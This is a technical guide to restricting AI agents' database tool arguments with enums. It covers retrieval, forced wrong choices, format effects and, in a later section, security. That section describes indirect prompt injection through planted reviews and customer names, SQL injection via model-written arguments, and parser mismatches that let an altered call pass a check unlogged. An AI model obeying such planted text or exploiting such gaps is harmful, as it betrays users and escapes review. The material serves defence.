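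A developer who runs an open-weight model can constrain its output to a very long list of names without showing it the list. A program stores the permitted names in a prefix tree, where names that begin with the same tokens share a branch. As the model writes, the program follows its path through the tree and allows only tokens that continue a stored name. The work at each step depends on the branches at that point, not on the total number of names. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao et al., 2021) used this method to make a model name one of about six million Wikipedia articles.

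The list takes no room in the prompt, but the model can't read it and must infer the name from the question and its training. That is feasible for a name like "Meyer Tools" but not for an identifier like C-20417, so the tree should hold names, which code then translates into identifiers.

### When the agent writes its own SQL

If a user asks for finished orders and the column stores "COMPLETED", an agent that writes its own SQL has to learn that value before it writes the filter.

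For a column with few values, the developer can put all of them in the prompt, or the agent can ask the database:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT status FROM orders ORDER BY status LIMIT 50;
```

For a column with thousands of values, a program has to find the relevant ones. The usual procedure, known as value retrieval, has these steps:

1. A program builds an index of the distinct text values in the database, with the table and column of each.
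2. A model or a simple parser picks out the phrases in the question that may refer to stored values, such as "Alcoa".
3. The program searches the index for similar values and ranks them by spelling, by meaning or by both.
4. It adds the best matches to the prompt, for example that `suppliers.name` contains "Alcoa Corp.".
5. The model writes the query with the stored spelling.

*CHESS* (Talaei, Pourreza and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind. A model extracts keywords from the question, and a hashing method finds stored values with similar spelling without comparing each keyword with every value in a large database. The system then ranks these values more carefully before passing them on.

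Matching by spelling works well for company names but poorly for codes. The string "S4" does not resemble "bonding", so the index must also cover the column with the station names, and the query must join the two tables or translate between name and code. Matching by meaning could link "finished" to "COMPLETED", but a two-letter code like "it" has little meaning to compare. When a column has few distinct values, showing the agent all of them is safer than relying on a search.

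Retrieval makes the right value available, but the model can still write another one. A program can parse the query, extract each value that a filter compares with a column, and check that the column contains it. This would catch `station_id = 'BOND-1'` before the query runs. The check doesn't work for ranges, partial matches or calculated values. It also needs an exception for valid values that aren't in use yet, such as a new order status.

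### Keeping the list current

A program should generate the enum from the table that the query searches:

```sql
SELECT station_id, name FROM stations ORDER BY station_id;
```

The query includes closed stations so that a user can still ask about one that the factory shut last year, since its records are still in the database. The query also returns the stations in a fixed order. Otherwise, the database may return the same stations in a different sequence, and the provider would treat the result as a new prompt.

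A generated list can still be out of date if another part of the system keeps an old copy. In Chethan's system, the simulator and the tools read their failure codes from the same configuration in memory, which Chethan argues makes it structurally impossible for them to diverge. But the system also cached the finished tool schema. After a switch from the aerospace plant, with 24 failure codes, to the pharmaceutical plant, with 27, the cached schema still held the aerospace codes, and the system rejected three valid pharmaceutical ones. Chethan fixed this by clearing the cache whenever a new configuration loads.

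The report doesn't explain why the system rejected only three codes. Pharmaceutical codes cover faults such as tablet hardness, which an aerospace list is unlikely to include, so the old list should have excluded nearly all 27. Perhaps the agent had tried only three when Chethan noticed.

The rejections at least made the defect visible. Under strict mode, the model could have written only aerospace codes, which would have matched nothing in the pharmaceutical database. The enum would then have caused an empty result for a value that doesn't exist in the plant, which is the failure it was meant to prevent.

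One drawback of frequent updates is the delay while each changed schema compiles. OpenAI's guide to structured outputs is inconsistent about this delay. According to one note, the first request with any schema is slower, but according to another, this applies only to fine-tuned models. A developer who changes lists often should measure the delay.

The second drawback is that changing an enum invalidates part of the prompt cache. Tool definitions come near the start of the prompt, and a cache can reuse only the part before the first change. Adding one station can therefore force the provider to process the rest of the tool definitions and the whole conversation again at full price. This might happen a few times a year for stations, but it happens at nearly every question for an enum rebuilt from search results.

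An application can limit compilation delays and prompt cache misses by replacing the schema only when the list of values has changed, preferably between conversations. If the list changes several times a day, a string parameter with the values listed in its description may be the better choice. With Anthropic, new values in a description cause no compilation delay, although they still break the prompt cache. The application's code then has to reject unlisted values, which it can do by checking them against the live table.

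## When the permitted value is the wrong one

Suppose a user asks the factory agent how many defects the painting station had this week, but the factory has no painting station. With an enforced enum of S1 to S6, the agent faces a forced choice, because any call it makes must name one of those stations and none of them is correct. It may pick S6, final assembly, as the closest match. The query then returns 12 real defects from S6, and the agent reports them as the painting station's.

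With a free string, the model might write PAINT-1. The query would return nothing, and the agent might report that the painting station had no defects. That answer is also misleading, since it implies that the station exists, but it contains no figures from another station. Ordinary code could have caught PAINT-1 by checking it against the list, but the same check will always accept S6.

An empty result is worse than a forced choice when the station exists and the model has only got its code wrong. The query for BOND-1 hid the worst station on the line, S4, which a model reading a labelled list would probably have found. Forced choice is worse when the thing the user asked about doesn't exist, because the query returns real figures for something else and they look like an answer. It is also worse when the tool changes data, because a cancellation request with the wrong listed order number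 cancels somebody else's order, while one with a fabricated number has no effect.

Validation before execution can lead to the same error one step later. The check rejects PAINT-1 and returns the six valid stations, and the model may then resubmit with S6. The error message should therefore include an instruction to consult the user if no station matches.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking never makes a correct value less likely if it is on the list of permitted values. If it isn't, masking reduces its probability to zero, and the wrong permitted values can only become more likely.

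Suppose the model would write "none" after the painting question 90% of the time, S6 6% of the time and one of the other five codes 4% of the time. If "none" is not on the list, masking divides the remaining probabilities by 0.1, so the model writes S6 60% of the time.

### Evidence from restricted tool names

The closest test of this problem concerns tool names rather than database values. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* tested four small models choosing tools, first in free text and then under constrained decoding with an enum of the tool names. The benchmarks were RoTBench, which measures whether the model selects the right tool, and MetaTool, which includes "reliability" questions for which no tool is suitable and the right answer is "None".

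| Model | RoTBench selection, free text | RoTBench selection, enum | MetaTool reliability, free text | MetaTool reliability, enum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4% | 65.7% | 83.6% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 56.2% | 62.9% | 43.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 58.1% | 64.8% | 53.5% | 66.2% |

On RoTBench (single-turn requests), the enum helped every model. According to the paper, this was because it eliminated format errors. The models may therefore not have become any better at choosing between tools.

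On the reliability questions, Qwen2.5-3B lost almost 23 points. The paper's explanation is that the enum probably biases the model towards naming a tool even when none is appropriate. This is plausible, but the other three models stayed level or improved, Llama3.2-3B by almost 29 points. The enum also contained "None", so Qwen2.5-3B had a correct value available and often didn't use it.

The answer format also changed. The free-text prompt asked for a name and a brief explanation, and the scorer accepted any reply that contained "None" and no tool name. The constrained answer could hold only one value. Some of the drop may come from this difference rather than from the restriction itself.

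### Giving the model a way out

The obvious remedy is to add a value such as "not_listed" to the enum, but a model may ignore that value, as the result for Qwen2.5-3B shows, or use it too often, as other tests show.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) measured the effect of adding an "Unknown" option to questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose it for 42.4% of the questions in FLD and 19.4% of those in FOLIO, two tests of logical deduction. Without the option, it had answered 78.4% and 87.0% of them correctly. It chose "Unknown" for only 1.4% of the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 0.2% of the science questions in ARC. The paper also replaced "Unknown" with synonyms and random words, and concluded that adding an option triggers the behaviour, whatever the option means.

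Matching "bonding" to a list that includes a bonding station requires very little deduction, so the cost there should be small.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found both errors in models that answer questions about images. The models sometimes chose "None of the above" when the right answer was present, and often guessed when it was absent. They abstained reliably only in easy cases, where the wrong options came from unrelated subjects. By analogy, if neither "the canteen" nor "the painting station" is on a list of stations, a model should recognise the canteen's absence more often.

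The wording of the instruction also matters. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) distinguishes between telling a model to abstain if it is unsure and telling it to abstain if none of the choices is correct. The second instruction suits a "not_listed" value. A model that is unsure whether the user means riveting or bonding should ask, since both stations exist.

In a nullable parameter, null naturally means that the user named no station and wants figures for the whole factory. If null also has to cover the non-existent painting station, the tool may answer a question about that station with the whole factory's defects. The two cases therefore need separate values. Code must also intercept "not_listed" before the query runs; otherwise the query would search for a station of that name and return the usual empty result.

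The agent can also avoid a forced choice by asking the user instead of calling the tool. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to reply with empty parameters or a fixed sentence when the input doesn't fit the task. A developer can write, "If the user's station is not on the list, ask which one they mean." Most providers let a developer force the model to call a tool, and this setting must be off for the model to ask a question instead.

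Models differ greatly in how reliably they avoid calling a function that doesn't fit the request. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested this with requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard for which the available function was irrelevant. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0% and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%. Llama and Mistral were almost equally accurate on requests that did need a call, at 55.5% and 54.5%, so a developer who tests only such requests would miss the difference between them.

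Enforcing the schema didn't make those two models' calls more accurate, because their calls were already valid in form. It did raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%, and Verma thinks it mainly fixed calls that had the right content but the wrong format.

Permission to ask has a cost too. In Fox's expense tests, gpt-4.1-mini sometimes asked for clarification when the request already contained enough information.

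### Describing and naming the values

A model can also choose the wrong value when the right one is on the list. Fox found that enums with a description did better than enums without one, but a larger test on tools had more mixed results. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, each model rewrote the tool descriptions as one or two clear sentences and then answered in free text.

| Model | Reliability, original | Reliability, rewritten | Similar tools, original | Similar tools, rewritten |
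|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6% | 91.5% | 48.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% | 83.0% | 59.6% | 65.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 43.6% | 64.1% | 55.0% | 45.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.5% | 76.9% | 61.5% | 61.1% |

The rewritten descriptions helped every model recognise when no tool was suitable. They helped only the Qwen models choose between similar tools, and Llama3.2-3B became almost 10 points worse at this. Perhaps the new descriptions made that model more likely to answer "None", which is the right answer to all the reliability questions and none of the others. A developer who changes the descriptions should therefore test both kinds of question.

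JSON Schema's enum keyword has no place to describe each value, so details such as whether curing belongs to the bonding station have to go in the parameter's description.

Readable values can help even when the descriptions are good. In one version of RoTBench, which replaces the tool names with reversed or random strings but keeps the descriptions, Llama3.1-8B's rate of selecting the right tool fell from 58.1% to 31.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 49.5% to 28.1%. Swapping real names between tools did less harm, and Llama3.1-8B still reached 48.6%. The paper's explanation is that models benefit from plausible names, even when they belong to the wrong tools.

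Like the random strings, the station code S4 gets all its meaning from the description, which is another reason to have the model write "bonding" instead. The values should start with different words where possible, because masking can distort the choice between longer names.

The same paper also renamed each tool to suit the model. The model suggested names based on the tool's description, and the new name was chosen from the tightest cluster of similar suggestions. Under the enum, renaming raised Qwen2.5-3B's reliability from 60.9% to 74.5% but lowered Llama3.2-3B's from 72.3% to 65.5%. Names that suit a model evidently don't guarantee that it will answer "None" when it should.

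### Parameters that the model need not choose

Microsoft's *Using Codes to Increase Adherence to Prompts* (2026) reports a case in which a meaningless word worked better than a number. The developers wanted their agent to request exactly nine search results every time, to compare search settings. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 68.4% of 1,135 calls. They then replaced the number with a parameter called "code", told the model to set it to "dinosaur", and had the search service translate that word into nine results. The model complied in all 1,135 calls.

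Microsoft suggests that models adjust a setting when they understand what it does, and have no reason to adjust a meaningless word. This is a guess, because the developers changed the parameter's name as well as its value and never tried a code word with a meaning. The model also had to copy a fixed value, whereas with a station it has to work out which value the user means, and it can't do that from a word like "dinosaur" without a description.

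The developers thought it cleaner not to expose such a parameter, but their agent software made this difficult at first. In the factory, the user's login may already determine which plant the question is about. If code adds that plant to the query, the model can't choose the wrong one.

### Showing which station the tool used

A tool can return the name of the station along with its figures:

```json
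{ "station_id": "S6", "station_name": "Final assembly", "defects": 12 }
```

The agent can now notice that "painting" in the question differs from "Final assembly" in the result. If the result contained only "S6", the agent would need to remember what the code stands for. Anthropic recommends that tools return names because these are more likely than technical identifiers to inform what the agent does next, but it gives no figures for this effect.

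The application can also print the station's name above the answer without relying on the model. A user who asked about painting and sees "Final assembly, last 7 days" can spot the error immediately. This is probably the most dependable remedy, since the user knows which station they meant.

### The schema before and after

This is the original parameter, which is mandatory:

```json
"station_id": {
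  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["S1", "S2", "S3", "S4", "S5", "S6"]
}
```

And this version applies most of the remedies:

```json
"station_as_asked": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "description": "The station in the user's own words, or null if the user named none."
},
"station": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "enum": ["milling", "drilling", "riveting", "bonding",
           "testing", "assembly", "not_listed", null],
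  "description": "milling = CNC milling; drilling = holes for fasteners; riveting = rivets; bonding = adhesive joints, including curing; testing = non-destructive testing; assembly = final assembly. Use not_listed if the user named a station that is none of these. Use null if the user named no station."
}
```

Before the query runs, code handles the new value:

```python
if args["station"] == "not_listed":
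    return {
        "error": f"No match for {args['station_as_asked']!r}. "
                 "Ask the user which of these stations they mean.",
        "stations": list(STATIONS.values()),
    }
```

If the model uses "not_listed" too readily, the user has to answer an unnecessary question, which is a much smaller problem than a report on the wrong station. The first parameter also makes errors easier to find in the log, because "painting" beside "assembly" looks more suspicious than "S6" on its own. Nobody seems to have tested this pairing, so a developer should check that the extra parameter doesn't reduce accuracy.

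### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

An enforced enum might also cause wrong choices if restricting a model's output makes it reason less well. Researchers have disputed this since 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in formats such as JSON or XML, and that stricter formats did more harm. The company dottxt, which develops the constrained-decoding library Outlines, replied that year that the paper had compared constrained and unconstrained answers unfairly.

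Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated two possible causes: asking for a format in the prompt and masking tokens through constrained decoding. Six open models averaged 61.5% on reasoning tests when they answered freely. Asking for a format lowered this to 57.3%, and adding constrained decoding lowered it to 55.7%, so the request caused most of the loss. Three recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when asked for a format.

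Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, nevertheless found a large loss for the same Claude model. On hard mathematics problems, Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% with free reasoning to 52.5% with JSON, while the stronger Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Fan's format required separate fields for the problem, the known values, the approach and a verified solution, and the token limit cut off many of Haiku's answers. That probably explains much of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues, but not all of it, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with enough tokens. Fan concludes that a format does harm when the task already takes a model close to its limits.

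Verma reached the opposite conclusion about the cause. In tests of three open models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by −5.7 to +3.4 points, while constrained decoding lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Nguyen and colleagues then found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding in eleven open models when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. The gains were largest, up to 17.4%, when the constraint also ruled out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters.

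Some of this disagreement comes from scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if a program can't extract it in the required format. Lee and colleagues search the text for the answer when the format is broken. If a model reasons in plain text instead of the requested JSON and reaches the right answer, it gets no credit under the first rule and full credit under the second. A constraint that prevents such responses therefore appears to do harm only under the second rule. The large loss for Llama-3.1-8B may have a similar cause.

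*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports the experiment most like a database call. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, 91.5% of the entries were correct. With an enforced schema, only 48.0% were, although every entry was valid in form in both cases. Of the 104 failures with the schema, 102 had only the duration wrong. For example, a request for 30 minutes became a 180-minute meeting, which a calendar would accept.

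Masking alone can't easily account for this result. If a model's most likely output already satisfies the constraint, the mask leaves it unchanged, and here every unconstrained output passed the validity check. Either the enforced schema also constrained something the check ignored, such as field order or spacing, or the two runs differed in another way. The errors were also concentrated in a single field, which suggests a specific fault more than a general loss of reasoning. The result is still a good reason to compare the arguments themselves, not just the share of valid calls, before and after turning on strict mode.

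### A short argument after free reasoning

Most of the harm in these studies occurs when a model has to reason and format its answer at the same time. A station name is only a few tokens long, and a model can do its reasoning before it starts the call. The evidence for this order is fairly consistent:

- Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer. Compared with a single formatted answer, this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened two.
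- Fan found that reasoning first and formatting later recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku 4.5 and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.
- Nguyen and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed and constrained only the short answer that a second model extracted from it. Accuracy rose by 2.8 to 5.8 points for all six models in that test.

The last of these is the closest to an enum argument, since the constraint applied only to a short final value. None of the three tests used database arguments, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling. But Liu and colleagues did test tool calls, and constraining the first call made no difference to Qwen3-4B's success rate.

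The risk is greater when the call is the first thing the model writes. When Fan made GPT-4o-mini submit its answers to hard mathematics problems through a function call, the model wrote almost no reasoning and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. Finding a station on a labelled list takes far less reasoning, so the loss should be much smaller. It could still matter for a question such as "the station before the one that failed inspection", which takes several steps to answer.

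A developer can reduce this risk by leaving the model's reasoning mode on and not forcing a tool call. If a model has no reasoning mode, the order of the parameters may help a little. OpenAI generates the fields of a structured output in the order the schema lists them, so the revised schema puts `station_as_asked` before `station` to make the model write down what the user asked for before it has to choose from the list.

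## What an enum stops when the input is hostile

The errors so far were accidental, such as a model guessing a code or picking the nearest station. An attacker wants a particular value to reach the query, and can either ask the agent directly to use it or plant instructions in text the agent will later read, such as a product review or a delivery note. The second method is called indirect prompt injection.

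Error rates measured on honest requests don't carry over to attacks. Suppose a model picks the wrong listed order in one honest request out of a hundred. An attacker who finds wording that causes this error may be able to cause it nearly every time, and will choose the order that does the most damage.

### SQL injection through an argument

SQL injection is an old attack on applications that build a query by joining pieces of text. Here are two ways to run the factory query:

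```python
# Unsafe: the argument becomes part of the SQL text
db.execute("SELECT * FROM defects WHERE station_id = '" + station_id + "'")

# Safe: the argument travels separately, as a value
db.execute("SELECT * FROM defects WHERE station_id = ?", [station_id])
```

In the first version, a quotation mark inside the argument can end the value early, and the database reads whatever follows as SQL. In the second, the question mark reserves a place for the value, which the code sends separately as a bound parameter. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a standard guide for web developers, recommends bound parameters as the first defence. The developer writes all the SQL in advance, so the database can always distinguish code from data.

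With an agent, the attacker's text reaches the query through the model, which writes the argument. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to code that trusts its output, rather than creating the weakness itself. *MCPGuard* (2025) reports that some servers offering tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) build SQL queries from the model's unchecked arguments.

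It is unclear how common the problem is in practice. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) collects 24 flaws in MCP software that were publicly disclosed up to February 2026. It attributes 18 of them to insufficient input validation but classifies none as SQL injection. Most of the 18 let an attacker run commands or reach files on the server, so they involve the same mistake outside database queries.

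An enforced enum prevents SQL injection through the parameter it covers. None of the codes S1 to S6 contains a quotation mark, so even the unsafe query runs as the developer intended. But if the tool also takes a free-string phrase for searching defect notes, an attacker can use that parameter instead.

The protection also depends on the enum's values being harmless. A list generated from customers' names may include O'Brien, whose apostrophe breaks a query built by joining strings, even without an attacker. A customer could also register a name containing malicious SQL. OWASP warns that validated data is not necessarily safe to join into a query. A developer should bind every value as a parameter, including those from an enum.

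Binding is no substitute for the enum either, since a safely bound BOND-1 still returns no rows.

Bound parameters don't help much when the agent writes the SQL itself, because the model then controls the structure of the query as well as its values. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) found that applications built with LangChain, a framework for connecting models to databases, were highly susceptible to hostile requests. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026 without success, though they didn't refine the prompts.

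A model can't be relied on to refuse a harmful request, so they recommend limits that apply whatever the model writes. The agent's database account should have read-only access, and a program should parse each query and reject any that would delete data or touch a table that isn't on an approved list.

### Column names and sort orders

A bound parameter can stand only for a value, not for the name of a column or table, or for the keywords ASC and DESC that set the sort order. If a user wants stations ranked by defects, code has to put the column name into the SQL text. An enum is the usual answer here, together with a mapping in code:

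```python
COLUMNS = {"defects": "defect_count", "output": "units_produced"}
DIRECTIONS = {"ascending": "ASC", "descending": "DESC"}

query = ("SELECT station_id, defect_count, units_produced "
         "FROM weekly_totals WHERE week = ? "
         f"ORDER BY {COLUMNS[sort_by]} {DIRECTIONS[direction]}")
db.execute(query, [week])
```

The tool's schema lists "defects" and "output" for `sort_by`, and the two directions for `direction`. Even if the provider treats these enums as hints, the mapping raises an error for any unlisted value before the query runs. The SQL text contains only words that the developer wrote, and the week remains a bound parameter.

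OWASP recommends this kind of mapping, but considers it a sign of poor design when a tool lets users choose among tables or columns. Many reporting tools can't avoid offering a choice of columns, since ranking by a chosen column is an ordinary request. Developers can more easily avoid offering a choice of tables by writing a separate tool for each one.

Some database tool frameworks treat values and names differently. ScyllaDB's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* describes ordinary parameters, which go into a prepared statement, and template parameters, which the software inserts into the query text before preparing the statement. It recommends template parameters only when a name in the query has to vary. Starburst's *Parameterized query tools usage examples* shows one parameter type for values from a fixed list and another for column references, which the software validates.

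A developer should look for free-string parameters that the application uses as names in SQL. For example, strict mode would not prevent an injection if an application pasted the free-string column name from OpenAI's order-query example into its SQL.

### Values that belong to somebody else

An attacker doesn't always need SQL injection to reach restricted data. OWASP points out that an attacker can replace one permitted value with another that refers to data the application may read but the attacker may not.

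Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a documented case of this. A shop's chatbot took an order number from the conversation and looked it up without checking who had placed the order. It gave a stranger other customers' email addresses and shipping details. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, and nothing limited how many a visitor could try.

An enum of all existing orders would not have helped, because it would have included every number the attacker wanted. It could also have put other customers' order numbers in the prompt, where the model might reveal them. Validation before execution would also have accepted the numbers if it checked only that they existed.

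The query itself should check ownership:

```sql
SELECT status, shipped_at FROM orders
WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

The model supplies the order number. The application takes the customer's identifier from the login session, so nothing the user or the model writes can change it. If the order belongs to another customer or doesn't exist, the query returns no rows. In both cases the tool should report that the account has no such order, because different messages could let an attacker find out which order numbers are real.

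An application can also build the enum separately for each user, listing only that customer's orders. This also helps with accidental errors, because the model has fewer orders to confuse. But caching needs care, because an outdated schema like the one in Chethan's system could show one customer's orders to another.

The query still needs its ownership check even with a per-user list. Another program may call the same tool without going through the model, and an order's owner may change after the application has built the list.

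Database permissions can limit the damage if a check is missing. OWASP advises giving each application's database account only the access it needs, if necessary through a view, which can expose only part of a table. The factory agent could use a read-only account with access to defects and output but not employees' names.

### Injected text that chooses from the list

Access checks don't help when the user is entitled to every value on the list and an attacker influences which one the model picks. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 144 cases of this kind, where the agent makes the call the user wanted, but text planted in an email, a review or a transaction note changes an argument, such as the recipient of a payment. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 93.06% of cases on Qwen3.6-27B and 57.64% on GPT-4o.

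Wang and colleagues did not test enums specifically. An enforced list of saved payees should stop a payment to an account that isn't on it, but would not stop one to the wrong saved payee. If an order tool has an `action` parameter with the values "hold", "refund" and "cancel", planted text can still push the model towards "cancel".

AuthorityFlow, a defence against hostile input, checks where each argument's value came from. Before the agent proposes a call, the system uses the user's request to decide which sources may determine which facts. It then traces each argument to the text that supports it and blocks the call if that source has no authority over that parameter. For example, a review may inform a summary of a hotel, but not the location that the agent sends to a booking tool.

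| Results with Qwen3.6-27B | Attack succeeds | Task completed, no attack | Task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.06% | 90.28% | 3.47% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 82.64% | 27.08% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair of blocked calls | 9.03% | 84.72% | 58.33% |
| CaMeL, an earlier defence | 0.69% | 43.75% | 29.17% |

The agent completes fewer ordinary tasks with the defence. CaMeL blocks almost every attack, but fewer than half of the ordinary tasks succeed. Few developers would accept that loss for a tool that only reads defect counts. For a tool that moves money, a developer could instead ask the user to confirm each payment, with the recipient's name taken from the database.

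The difference between listing allowed values and enforcing them matters more when the input is hostile. In Fox's tests, where the input was honest, a string parameter whose description listed the values did about as well as an enum with a description. But the description is only an instruction to the model, and planted text can contain a conflicting one.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this with a concert ticket assistant that could fetch web addresses. Their prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse any other. This stopped all direct attacks on all seven models. They then planted a review containing a false claim that the list had changed. Llama 3.3 70B followed it in all ten trials, while the other six models never did. Code that enforced the list would have blocked Llama's request.

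An enum can also limit what an attack passes from one step of an agent's work to the next. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends enums and fixed schemas between steps because they remove free-form channels that could carry hidden instructions. Suppose one model reads customers' emails and may output only "refund", "complaint" or "question". A second model, which has database access, receives only that word, so a hostile email can cause the wrong label but can't give the second model an instruction. OpenAI adds that such measures "don't fully remove" the risk.

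The simplest precaution is to shorten the list of permitted values. If the agent never needs to cancel orders, the list should not include "cancel", and the tool's database account should not have permission to cancel them.

### Stored text in the tool definition

Generating an enum from the database keeps it current, but it also copies stored text into the tool definition. Anthropic and OpenAI both put these definitions in the system prompt. If customers choose their own company names, one could register a name that reads as an instruction to the model. The name would then appear in the system prompt, where models tend to follow instructions.

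OpenAI warns against putting untrusted text in developer messages, which take precedence over user messages, because doing so gives attackers "the highest degree of control". The same reasoning applies to enums, though the warning doesn't mention them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the model processes every field of a tool's schema, so any field can carry an injected instruction. This point is about malicious tool servers, but a customer who can write to a column whose values appear in the enum has a similar, narrower opportunity.

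Nobody seems to have measured how often an instruction hidden in an enum value works. The nearest figure is from *COPEX*, in which Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models against attacks through tool servers. The attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time on average, ranging from 44.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73.9% for Grok 4.3. That average covers hostile schemas, tool results and server behaviour together, so the rate for enum values alone could be very different.

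A second model can scan tool definitions for suspicious text. In a smaller test by Birhan and colleagues, scanning the user's request, the schemas and the tool results together cut the success of eight attacks by 48.8%. Their scanner examined each schema only when the system first registered the tool, so it would miss a hostile name added when the list was regenerated.

Escaping special characters can help against SQL injection but doesn't solve this problem. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) explains that a database parses SQL by fixed rules, whereas a language model has no clear boundary between instructions and data.

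Enums are safer when built only from text that the company's staff control, such as station names. For customers, the enum can list internal identifiers, or the agent can use a lookup tool. A lookup tool still shows the model any hostile name that matches a search, and the model may follow instructions in it. But the name appears as a tool result, and only in conversations where a search matches it, whereas a shared enum would put it in every user's prompt.

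### When the value checked is not the value used

A check before the query protects the database only if the query uses the value that the check approved. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, November 2026) showed that this can fail. A tool call travels as JSON text, and several programs may parse it on the way, including the provider's server, a gateway, the check and the program that runs the query. The JSON standard leaves some details of interpretation open, so the check and the final program can interpret the same text differently. The check then approves one call and the program runs another. The log records the approved call, so a later review finds nothing wrong.

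Seventeen configurations of parsers and validators received identical input, and most pairs disagreed on some of it. In one test on a simulated airline, an attacker who could alter calls in transit cancelled another customer's reservation, even though every component worked correctly by its own rules.

Strict mode can't prevent this, because it constrains only what the provider generates, not what happens to the call afterwards. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also found that validating against the schema failed when the final program parsed the original text again.

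The defence that worked parses each call once, including any JSON text inside an argument, and keeps only the fields in the approved schema. The check and the query then use that same parsed object. If the object has to cross a network, a cryptographic seal tied to the call's identifier protects it from changes. This defence stopped every constructed attack and all 7,412 crafted inputs, without blocking any of 1,120 harmless calls.

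For an agent that runs in a single program, most of this takes a few lines. With the `resolve` function for stations, the code could be:

```python
args = json.loads(raw_arguments)         # parse once
result = resolve(args["station_id"])     # check the value
if "error" in result:
    return result
rows = db.execute(QUERY, [result["match"]])
```

The query takes its value from `result`, not `raw_arguments`, and uses only the `station_id` field. A developer should still set `additionalProperties` to false in the schema so that a validator rejects calls with undeclared fields.

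## Testing the choice on your own database

None of the published comparisons separates all the effects that matter to a developer. Chethan's experiment, for example, had no version that showed the model the list of allowed values without enforcing it. A developer can separate the effects by testing the same questions on several versions, called arms, of one tool. The example here uses the factory's station parameter with the readable values of the revised schema: milling, drilling, riveting, bonding, testing, assembly and not_listed. Code translates the six station names into S1 to S6.

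### Seven versions of one tool

| Arm | What the model sees | What happens to an unlisted value |
|---|---|---|
| Free string | The parameter's name and purpose | The query runs |
| Described string | The same, plus the list of values in the description | The query runs |
| Enum as a hint | The same list as an enum, with strict mode off | The query runs |
| Enforced enum | The same schema, with strict mode on | The model can't write it |
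| Enforced enum with descriptions | The same, plus what each value covers | The model can't write it |
| Free string with validation | The same as the free string | Code rejects it and returns the list, up to three times |
| Lookup tool | A search tool, and a free string for its result | Code rejects it |

Three pairs of arms each isolate one effect:

- **Information:** free string against described string.
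- **Enforcement:** enum as a hint against enforced enum.
- **Guidance:** enforced enum against enforced enum with descriptions.

The hint arm has to set `strict` to false explicitly, because OpenAI's Responses API may otherwise turn strict mode on. The arms that run queries with unlisted values should use a read-only copy of the database.

Validation and the lookup tool are practical alternatives, but neither isolates a single effect. A rejection message that lists the permitted values gives the model information as well as another attempt. Sigdel and Baral propose three levels of detail for the message: a generic "invalid tool call", one that names the field and the expected type, and one that also lists the permitted values. Running the validation arm with the first message and then the third would show how much the list helps.

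The model version, system prompt and reasoning effort should be the same in every arm. In Fox's tests, gpt-5.3-codex matched the expected category every time at low reasoning effort and 88% of the time at medium, with the same schema.

Two further checks test the experiment itself. The first is to run one arm twice to see how much the results differ by chance, much as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model. The second is to count the fabricated values in the plain free-string arm. If there are hardly any, the questions are too easy to show how much a list of valid values helps.

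### The questions

| Kind | Number | Example | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 300 | "How many defects did bonding have last week?" | A query for bonding |
| Rephrased | 40 questions, 3 new wordings each | "the gluing station" | The same station for every wording |
| Ambiguous | 60 | "How is machining doing?" (milling or drilling) | The agent asks which one |
| Missing station | 60 | "How many defects did painting have?" | The agent replies that there is no such station |
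| Truly empty | 60 | "Riveting defects on Sunday", when the plant was closed | A query for riveting, and the answer "none" |

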